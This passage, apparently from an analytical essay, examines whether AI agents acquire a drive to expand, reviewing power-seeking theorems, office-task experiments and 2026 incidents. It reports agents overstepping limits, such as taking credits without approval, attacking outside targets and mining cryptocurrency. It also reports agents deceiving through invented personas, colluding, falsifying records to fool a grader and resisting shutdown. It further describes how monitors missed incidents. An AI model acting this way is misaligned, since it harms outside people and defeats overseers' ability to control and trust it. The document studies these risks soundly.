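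Turner and colleagues also proved that, for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, most permutations make it optimal to avoid shutdown when it can settle elsewhere. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the proportion from at least half to at least three-quarters in this example, where the agent can settle in four places, counting shutdown. Each place has the highest reward in a quarter of the permutations (leaving ties aside), so shutdown is optimal in at most a quarter of them. That share can be far smaller in a larger environment, and the paper suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

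However, greater power does not always make an option more attractive. In another example from Turner and colleagues, one route leads to three final destinations and another leads directly to two of them. With random rewards, the longer route has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But the direct route is optimal two-thirds of the time, because the agent's favourite destination is usually one of those two and the longer route would be a detour. Acquiring spare servers can likewise be a detour for an agent that already has enough to finish its work.

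These results concern options and shutdown, and the two-room example contains no resources to accumulate. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but the proofs cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Real systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their environment. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

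### Goals that fit the training

A reward function picked from all permutations is a poor model of a trained system, because developers choose rewards that favour what they want. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

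The goals in such a set can later lead to different behavior. In the video game CoinRun, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training perfectly. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that the agent enters a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on but can't return to any state it visited in training. Training didn't constrain the rewards of the new states, so swapping those rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but if it carries on it can return to some of the other new states repeatedly. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the shutdown reward with that of one of these repeatable states therefore produces a goal that favours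 carrying on. With n repeatable states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is at least 90 per cent with nine repeatable states, and at least 99 per cent with 99.

The proof is valid, but it rests on strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. They assume that the agent learns a goal and that this goal is a random draw from the compatible set. They also assume that the agent is patient enough and that its new situation is completely cut off from the old ones. Finally, rewards must never be negative, because an agent that faced repeated losses might prefer to be shut down.

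The random draw is the most doubtful assumption. Trained networks usually carry over what they learned to similar situations, and a server agent that moved to a new data centre would find familiar jobs and familiar kinds of machine there. In CoinRun, for example, when the coin was displaced, the agent kept a goal that had worked in every level it had seen rather than acquiring an arbitrary one. Developers who understood how a system generalises could predict its goals much better than by counting those compatible with its training. Even if every assumption held, the result would concern self-preservation rather than expansion, because an agent could avoid shutdown for ever while keeping exactly 1,000 servers.

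### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

Thorstad objects to the whole method of counting. His counterexample replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states with no exit, where the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. The agent can only do something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. By the same theorem, entering Dreamland is then optimal for at least as many permutations as entering a room.

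If defenders of the theorems accept that most agents would walk into Dreamland, developers could easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland for every agent. Defenders could instead say that an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them alike. This is more plausible, but it means that we can't use the number of states in a region to predict whether an agent will go there. The same would apply to shutdown, which most agents avoid in the theorem because it is only one state.

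The dilemma seriously weakens predictions based on counting states, because a modeller can change the count by describing the environment differently. It weakens the informal argument less, because extra servers let an agent run more jobs however the modeller divides the world into states.

Thorstad's other main objection is that we learn little about any actual agent by permuting rewards. Suppose an agent in the two-room example assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to each place on the left, 1 to each place on the right, and 0 to everything else. It will shut down. It would go right if shutdown and one of the right-hand places swapped values, but it acts on the values it has. The permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with other values.

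He compares this to a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of permutations in which a crime comes out best, but it doesn't make a decently raised person any more likely to commit one. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this by considering only goals that fit the training, but they still draw at random from the goals that remain.

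Thorstad also thinks the informal case for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires far more than ordinary misalignment. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it would not disempower anyone to get more. To do that, it would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or be subject to what Thorstad calls rapid swamping, in which feasible gains towards some goal outweigh everything else. He doubts that language models will go so badly wrong, because they understand moral instructions well. He told GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give people tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

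That is evidence of moral understanding, but weaker evidence of how a model will act. The study of the July 2026 incident found that Claude Mythos 5 often attacked even where it recognised the harm when asked. Thorstad's point is more convincing as a reply to the worry that an AI will crudely misread an instruction than to the worry that it will recognise a harm and cause it anyway.

### Random desires without a bias towards resources

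Gallow concedes a great deal to the defenders of convergence. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices rational agents of this kind would tend to make. Sia's desires assign a value to each possible outcome. Gallow assumes that every outcome has the same expected value, that each value is as likely to fall a given amount above the average as below it, and that the values are independent.

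He proves that in any single decision, for any two options, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even when the choice is whether to acquire resources. As an example, he supposes that Sia's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving her own mind would only delay the milk.

Gallow does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, and in many decisions she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. She also tends to make choices that allow more choices later. Suppose she is shown ten prizes one at a time, and the game ends when she takes one. Each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, so about nine times in ten she passes up the first to keep the later ones available.

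Gallow shows that a bias towards more choices can work against survival and gaining resources. In one example, Sia can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. More of the possible plans begin with roulette, so if she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to choose safety. The biases can also be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts that leave different amounts to chance, Sia chooses them with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

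Turner and colleagues reach a different result mainly because they count possible goals differently. In their model an agent cares only about the states it visits, so a position with more options can offer everything that a position with fewer does. Gallow lets Sia care about anything, including how an outcome came about. She might dislike having stopped work to collect servers just as easily as she might like what the servers let her do. This is a fair way to represent complete ignorance about an agent, but it also explains much of Gallow's result, because nothing in the basic model makes a resource useful for later tasks. Developers, however, know that a server agent cares about finishing jobs, and that servers help with that.

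Sharadin (2024) argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that the available accounts, based on probability and on fit, undermine the frightening conclusion. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible.

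### Agents within reach of near-absolute power

Tarsney defends a limited form of convergence. In his model, an agent moves through a decision tree, and each position gives it a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over final outcomes that it could bring about. Its goals are random in the weak sense that no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly doesn't value every outcome equally.

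Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose one position over another if the first offers every lottery the second does and at least one more. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent could improve its prospects whatever it wanted, the agent chooses the larger set with probability 1. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's options in this way. Tarsney admits that applying the result to resources involves considerable idealisation, because gaining them usually means giving something up or closing off other possibilities.

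He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Which of two positions is more powerful can depend on how many outcomes would satisfy the agent. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, and one of the other nine is then drawn at random. In position B, the agent can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is satisfied with every outcome except one can guarantee success in A, but has only an 11/12 chance in B. An agent that is satisfied with just one outcome has a 1/9 chance in A and a 1/4 chance in B.

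This difficulty disappears when power is absolute, because an agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent that maximises expected utility could do better. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining such power, unless seeking it would have large drawbacks or their prospects are already very good without it. It may predict little about agents in a world like ours, where pursuing power is risky and even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything close to absolute power.

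An agent might also be averse to seeking power, even where power would serve its other goals. Tarsney suggests that someone who knows nothing about the agent should consider an aversion no more likely than an attraction, so the two should roughly cancel out. Developers, however, can train for the aversion, and he leaves open how hard it will be to do this reliably.

Convergence therefore gives premise 1 its weakest support where the argument starts, with small expansions. Twenty spare servers bring an agent nowhere near absolute power, and if it takes them, a rewarded habit or a mistaken idea of prudence is at least as likely an explanation as a plan. The instrumental reason to expand gets stronger as the opportunity gets larger. An agent with no interest in twenty servers could still have a strong reason to take over the company's whole network if it had a good chance of succeeding, so its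 restraint with the servers would be a poor guide to whether it would take the network.

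## Expansion observed in experiments and incidents

Premise 1 is a claim about real systems, and in 2023 there was hardly any evidence for it. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, surveyed the literature and interviewed six researchers working on the subject, none of them sceptics. Hadshar found no public example of a misaligned system seeking power, though there was plenty of evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. In a boat-racing game, an agent circled to hit targets for points and never finished the race. The closest evidence of power-seeking was that larger language models more often expressed a desire for power, but a model can express a desire without acting on it. One interviewee thought the systems of the time were not goal-directed enough to seek power. If that was right, examples should have begun to appear as companies built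 better agents.

### Shortcuts in simulated workplaces

Several early experiments measured behaviour other than expansion. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two that researchers used as proxies for power-seeking. In one, agents playing a strong chess program occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play. In the other, models solving maths problems sometimes overwrote a command that would have shut them down. Cheating at chess gains an agent nothing that lasts beyond the game, and resisting shutdown is self-preservation. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko also note in *Instrumental Choices* (2026) that ambiguous instructions explain much of the shutdown result.

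Other experiments measure what a model says it would do. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a model describes how it would handle a situation, such as organising a climate conference. A second model then estimates the probability that the answer shows a goal nobody requested, such as acquiring resources. These answers are weak evidence about what an agent would do with real tools.

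Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave agents tools and seven simulated office jobs. In one job, an agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It could scale services down and request an extension, or it could take credits from another team without the approval that company policy required. In another job, the agent could submit work through an account with higher privileges than its own. The instructions never mentioned these shortcuts. Each of ten models did eight versions of every job three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

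The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs in the basic version of the jobs, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers blocked the official route. Telling the agents that the job was critical made no difference.

This looks like overreach in pursuit of the task. Most of the agents that took a shortcut had tried the official route first. When that route was blocked, a model called GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's budget and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

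Two further versions of the jobs come close to directly testing for a drive to expand. Company policy permitted the shortcut in both versions, but it helped with the job in only one. The published differences imply that agents took the shortcut in about 8 per cent of runs when it was useful and in one run of 210 when it was useless. An agent that wanted credits or access for their own sake should have taken them in both versions. However, the jobs were short, so the agents had little reason to acquire extra credits or access for later, and two of the three jobs that produced most of the shortcuts involved maintenance or shutdown controls rather than resources.

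Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also describe a March 2026 study by Hopman and others that looked for scheming in realistic scenarios, including ones about acquiring resources. It too found low rates, but they were very sensitive to prompt snippets that encouraged the model to act as an agent with its own goals. A company could therefore accidentally raise the rate through how it words its instructions.

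### Self-replication

Research on self-replication has mostly measured models' ability to do it. RepliBench (2025) is one of several experiments showing that leading models can acquire resources, copy out model weights and set up computing when researchers prompt them or give them supporting software. *SOCK* (2025) defines self-replication as creating a separate, running copy with equivalent functions on an accessible device. It tested eight models on a range of tasks, and 65 per cent of the model-task pairs succeeded. Some tasks are much easier than others, since a copy can be on the same machine or a neighbouring one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figure probably understates what models can do in late 2026.

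None of this shows that a model would copy itself unasked. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) likewise argues that the rate of successful replication is a poor proxy for risk. It instead tested more than 20 agents under realistic operational pressure and measured overuse, meaning how often and how severely they replicated beyond control. It reports that the risk was widespread.

Overuse fits the definition of a drive to expand more closely than skill at making copies does, because it concerns excess copies. But it doesn't establish the cause, since an agent that overestimated demand would also start too many copies.

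### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing whether agents could find protected data in a simulated network, as a cybersecurity challenge. It gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed on the morning of 28 July that data was leaving a test system through a network that disguises the origin of traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

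AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

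Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. To find out whether this belief explained the attack, Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the point just before the model submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary it was working from, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, and then let the model continue in a simulation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample even with all 16.

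If a mistaken belief had been the main cause of the attacks, correcting it should have stopped them. Explicitly telling the model not to attack worked much better than telling it the facts, although Mythos 5 disregarded the instruction in 3 of 25 samples. The model's errors also all favored the view that the situation was staged. It treated signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as many programmers do, as evidence that the maintainer was a staged character. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they consider their evidence for this indirect.

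They also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each began with a summary of failed attempts at a cybersecurity challenge, so the model started out stuck. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver harmful code to somebody outside the challenge, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
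| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for Opus 5.5 should be more reassuring than the zero for GPT-5.5. Opus 5.5 mostly cited the limits of its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly found the attack too difficult, so a more able model with the same tendency as GPT-5.5 might have gone ahead. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real setting. The newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. This suspicion could explain part of the improvement,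 as it could for the falling rates in Anthropic's sandbox tests.

Mythos 5 meets the definition of a drive to expand in one respect: in most of the simulated runs, which began with it stuck, it sought access it had not been given. But this tendency depends on the task. Nothing in the investigation suggests that Mythos 5 would have kept gaining access after solving the challenge. One agent's behavior fits this view least well. It left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts, so the accounts remained useful after the run that created them, although only for the same kind of task.

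A separate incident with the same model supports the task-based explanation. While attempting another challenge, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email service instead. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task in this incident or in three others involving its models. The model's belief about whether it was on the real internet seems to have mattered more here than in AISI's case, because Mythos 5 stopped when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was, although less direct evidence barely changed its behaviour.

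### The attack on Hugging Face

A larger incident began at OpenAI in the same month. The company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructs what the agents did next.

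OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some discovered that they could leave messages in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents eventually joined this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work of finding a way to deceive the automatic grader, and one agent came to direct projects involving hundreds of others. On 11 July, the agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, hoping to learn how the grader worked. About 700 took part, and they reached private databases and code. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model involved as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. About 5 per cent of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

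A belief that the setting was simulated explains little of this behavior. METR found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task, and many wrote that it was not. One agent explained why it continued anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR used AI tools to classify the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, but didn't check the labels in detail. An agent could have several motives. The tools found that 97 agents wanted access to the grader or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 had a broader interest in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials. This broader interest is the best evidence in any of these incidents for a drive to expand, because it goes beyond any specific need. But it was rarely the main motive. For about 60 agents the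 main motive was information about the grader, and for about 30 it was solutions or records.

One leading agent seemed to lose interest in the attack after the access turned out to be less useful. It had hoped that Hugging Face's systems would let it replace the target programs with easier ones, but the agents it sent to look found no connection. An agent that valued access for its own sake would have had a reason to continue. This evidence is weak because the agent's record ends soon afterwards, and it may have run out of time.

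Overreach in pursuit of the assigned task doesn't explain everything either, because some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances in order to gather information for the others. One agent that still had a large budget left agreed to end its run early for such an experiment after other agents urged it to. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had sometimes required them to collaborate, so they may have carried a habit of helping into a setting where nobody wanted it. As a result, the agents as a group gained more access than most of them needed individually. By 13 July, they had administrator credentials for the software store, and METR doesn't know what, if anything, the agents did with these.

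The group expanded its access and influence without copying itself. OpenAI had launched every agent that joined, and coordinators could recruit agents that were already running. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at once for reasons METR could not determine. Most of the important agents disappeared, and their work on Hugging Face largely stopped.

### An agent in training that mined cryptocurrency

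The case that looks most like expansion also has the least evidence about motive. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a group using Alibaba's cloud service trained an agent called ROME to write software and use tools. Alibaba's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected a faulty configuration or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred, and they coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The team found from the logs that the agent had started the activity itself.

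It had diverted processors from training to mining, which raised the team's costs, and in one instance had opened a connection from the company's cloud to an outside computer. Nobody had asked for either action, and the tasks did not require them. This case differs from AISI's and OpenAI's, where the agents could explain how each step might help them succeed.

Overreach is therefore a poor explanation, at least if it means doing too much to finish an assigned job. *Let It Flow* calls the actions "instrumental side effects", but that label doesn't identify a goal that the money or the connection would have served. Believing the setting was simulated could explain why an agent ignored the risk of harm, but not why it chose mining.

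A drive to acquire resources would explain the mining, but so would imitation or random exploration. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that precede a reward. An agent trained on a lot of text about computers will sometimes try things that people do with powerful processors, including mining. To distinguish these explanations, the team could have checked whether mining became more common as training went on, whether the agent tried to keep the proceeds, and whether it looked for more processors when it had the chance. The case is good evidence that unrequested use of resources can arise in training, but much weaker evidence that the finished model had a lasting drive to expand.

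### How people found out

People noticed all of these incidents, which counts against any claim that dangerous behaviour by capable models is already invisible. The incidents also support the objection that more capable agents may do bigger and more visible things, because hundreds of cooperating agents left far more traces than one clumsy agent would have.

However, the incidents are weak evidence of how often detection fails, and they don't establish a trend. More incidents could come to light because models misbehave more, because companies run more agents with wider access, or because people look harder. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the motives behind the worst. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports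 that after its own incident, AISI checked about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

In the AISI, mining and OpenAI incidents, people noticed the behaviour because it disturbed something they were already watching for other reasons. AISI's alert came from general network security, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. A firewall exposed the mining. At OpenAI, the first sign was an outage on 4 July, which agents had caused by overloading the software store. The twenty spare servers in the running example would disturb nothing, so an organisation could catch every incident of this kind and still miss a slight drive to expand.

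Direct searches for misbehaviour had mixed results. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. The company later tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. This failure supports premise 2 more directly than the incidents do, since a model that argues more convincingly for a false conclusion could mislead its monitors without planning to. In tests, Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

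The agents at OpenAI went further and tampered with records of their own actions. METR found clear evidence of this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The attempts were small experiments and easy to spot, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic grader, not people. They believed the grader would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI had never set up that check. Still, falsified records can mislead anyone who relies on them, and METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler cases.

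OpenAI's experience also bears on premise 3, because the problem continued after the company noticed it. After the outage, OpenAI paused some tests, worked on the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and moved to a fresh copy of the software store, which erased the messages. It resumed its experiments on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, new agents had found another way to leave messages in the store and had set up the board they used to organise the attack on Hugging Face.

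## How a small drive in one system could come to outweigh its other goals

The agents in these incidents took large steps to finish particular tasks. The server agent's twenty spare machines are a much smaller step, but according to premise 4, even such a slight tendency has large effects, given enough capability and time. In a single system, this could happen if the drive came to outweigh the assigned task, if expansion became so easy that a weak drive was enough to justify it, or if small gains accumulated.

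### A weight of one in a thousand

Suppose an agent chooses whatever gives it the highest expected value, where

Value = (1 − ε)B + εR

Here B is how well the agent does its assigned task, from 0 for failure to 1 for perfect work. R is how many units of resources it holds beyond what the task needs, and ε (epsilon) is the weight of its drive to expand. With ε at 0.001, perfect work is worth 0.999 and each extra unit is worth 0.001. This is almost the same agent as the one that valued a finished job at 1,000 points and an extra server at 1 point.

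If the agent can get only 10 extra units, they add 0.01 in value, so to get them it would accept about a 1 per cent chance of failing at its task. If it can get a million units, they add 1,000, about a thousand times what the task is worth, so it would give up certain success for a one in a thousand chance of getting them. The agent has the same preferences in both cases but different opportunities.

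The drive overtakes the task at 999 units. If ε were one in a million, it would do so at about a million units. A smaller weight therefore postpones the problem without removing it, but only because each unit is worth as much to the agent as the one before. The result changes if extra units matter less and less:

| How the drive values resources | Added by 10 units | Added by a million units |
|---|---|---|
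| In proportion to the amount | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| By the square root of the amount | 0.003 | 1 |
| By the logarithm of one plus the amount | 0.002 | 0.014 |
| In proportion, up to a cap of 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The square-root drive overtakes the task just below a million units. The logarithmic drive never does in practice, since even 10⁸⁰ units, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, would add only 0.18. Premise 4 is therefore true of only some slight drives, and whether it holds depends more on how a drive's value grows with the number of units than on the drive's weight.

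Testers could learn something about how the drive grows with the number of servers by offering the server agent 10 idle servers and then 100, and measuring how much of its task it would give up each time. An agent that valued servers in proportion to their number would give up ten times as much for the larger offer, while a logarithmic one would give up about twice as much. But this would be weak evidence about a million servers, because testers wouldn't know whether the drive levels off beyond the range they tested.

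The source of the drive also helps indicate whether it could outweigh other goals. An agent with a habit of keeping a fixed margin of resources would stop once it had that margin. An agent that wants resources only as a means can't value them more than the goal they serve, so if the value of that goal is capped, the value of the resources is too. The worst case is an agent that has gaining more resources as a final goal, with no limit on how much it values having more.

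### Swamping

With a small addition, the weighted example also covers Thorstad's rapid swamping, in which one goal outweighs even the harm of disempowering humans. He distinguishes this from catastrophic underweighting, in which an agent gives that harm far too little weight from the start.

Suppose the agent also loses 1,000 if it disempowers people, about a thousand times what its task is worth. A drive whose value grows in proportion to the agent's resources cancels that loss at a million units and is worth ten times the loss at ten million. Swamping therefore requires a goal whose value keeps rising and an agent that can get enormous amounts of what it seeks, but not a serious error in the weights. Thorstad's example of green tea would probably not qualify, because people can drink only so much.

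Thorstad expects errors to become rarer and narrower as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. In the example, the drive's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the resources within reach. If the weight fell tenfold while those resources grew a thousandfold, the drive would have a hundred times more influence. However, better training might remove the drive or cap it, in which case the extra resources would hardly matter. The formula also assumes that an agent adds up its goals and maximises the total, and Thorstad notes that it isn't obvious that artificial agents work like this.

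### More capable agents with slightly wrong rewards

Experiments with simple agents show that greater capability can magnify the effects of an error in the reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, the blood sugar of a diabetic patient, and a video game. They wrote nine rewards that differed from the true objective and varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of their networks. More capable agents often earned more of the reward they were trained on but did worse on the true objective.

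In one traffic experiment, the true objective included short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge cars onto a motorway by slowing the other traffic slightly. Those with larger networks stopped the merging cars. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the motorway, but it left the passengers in the merging cars stuck.

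Pan and colleagues found sudden changes of this kind with four of the nine rewards, and caution that such changes come with little warning. The agent in the weighted example would also change suddenly if it had to choose between its task and extra resources. It would choose the task if offered 998 units of resources, but would take the resources if offered 1,000.

Five of the nine rewards led to bad results. Four of the nine had the kind of error in the example, where the reward includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong weights. Only one of those four led to bad results, because it penalised lane changes too lightly. The other four bad rewards measured the wrong thing or measured it in too few places. The video game reward that penalised jerky movement too lightly was a borderline case. Pan and colleagues did not count it as misaligned, although longer training eventually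 lowered the true score. These results are good evidence that capability can amplify errors, but weak evidence that a slightly wrong weight usually becomes serious.

Language models now exploit their rewards too. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program or playing down problems in their work. It describes this misalignment as still somewhat incoherent. This is not yet a single goal that outweighs all others, but an agent that pursues a high score could seek more access to raise it.

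### A theorem about imperfect objectives

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a theoretical argument for amplification. They study fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes. A robot with a random, untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels, so under their conditions the danger comes from competence.

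Their theorem gives the least information about the designer's real wishes that an objective must contain to be safe. The number of bits is at least

(1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective, and is large when safe outcomes are very rare. The factor 1/p arises because the agent probably can't reach the exact safe outcome a designer describes, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives.

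The size of this bound depends heavily on the assumptions. If the threshold is 0.5, the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective is 0.01, and p is one in a million, the bound is only about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure by supposing that identifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

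The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and doubt that generalisation would solve the problem, but they leave a fuller treatment for later work. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument when applied to language models, because they do generalise about what people want.

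They also prove that an imperfect objective can be useful if the agent's capability is suitably limited, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. One of their examples is a coding agent that manages an energy grid and earns its reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. A weak agent could hardly get its code accepted. A very capable one might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent of intermediate capability would make useful improvements without being able to do this.

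### Cheaper expansion

A drive can also have more effect without outweighing the task. An agent has a reason to take an extra server if

gain > cost of taking it + (chance of discovery × loss if discovered)

Suppose the server is worth 1 point to the agent, taking it uses up half a point in effort, and discovery would lose the agent 100 points. If the chance of discovery is 2 per cent, the expected loss, including effort, is 2.5 points, and the agent leaves the server alone. If the chance falls to 0.4 per cent, the expected loss is 0.9 points, and the agent takes it. Fading signs can therefore make a drive worth acting on when it wasn't before, as well as delaying correction. A more capable agent might also need less effort to take the server, which would reduce the expected loss further.

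However, greater capability also makes the alternatives easier. The agent might learn to finish its work with fewer servers, or to make a better case when it asks for more. Whether it expands without permission depends on how the options compare, so greater capability doesn't always favour expansion.

Even a very weak drive can determine what happens to resources that the task doesn't need. Suppose the server agent learns to do its night-time work with 700 of its 1,000 servers. The task gives it no preference about the other 300, so a drive with a weight of one in a billion could determine how it uses them. A capped drive could do the same until it reached its cap. But so could any other slight preference. If training had also given the agent a dislike of idle machines that was slightly stronger than the drive, it would switch the 300 servers off.

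### Gains that nobody takes back

Small gains can also add up over time. Suppose the server agent gains 10 servers a month and keeps them all. After ten years it has 1,200 extra servers, more than its approved allocation. If a routine review took back 5 per cent of the surplus every month, the surplus would level off at 200, because the review would then remove as many servers each month as the agent gains. In general, the surplus levels off at the monthly gain divided by the share that people take back each month.

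The surplus may instead grow by a percentage if it helps the agent gain more. A surplus that grows by 2 per cent a month is about eleven times as large after ten years. Despite this growth, the same 5 per cent review would halve the surplus about every two years. The reviewers wouldn't need to know why the agent had the servers, or whether it had a drive to expand.

Accumulation is most likely where nothing reverses it. Servers appear on a monthly bill, but a permission costs nothing to keep, so nobody may have a reason to revoke it. A steady habit that is harmless in one setting can also do great harm in another. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which an agent trained where trees were plentiful learned to chop them down as fast as possible, then deforested new environments.

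Replacing the agent interrupts this process if the successor lacks the drive and people check what it inherits. But the agent's holdings can outlast it. In AISI's test, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

### Agents that settle for enough

If the danger comes from goals without a limit, developers could try to build satisficers, which accept any option that is good enough, rather than maximisers, which look for the best one. A server agent that aimed only to finish 99 per cent of jobs on time would seem to have little use for a million machines.

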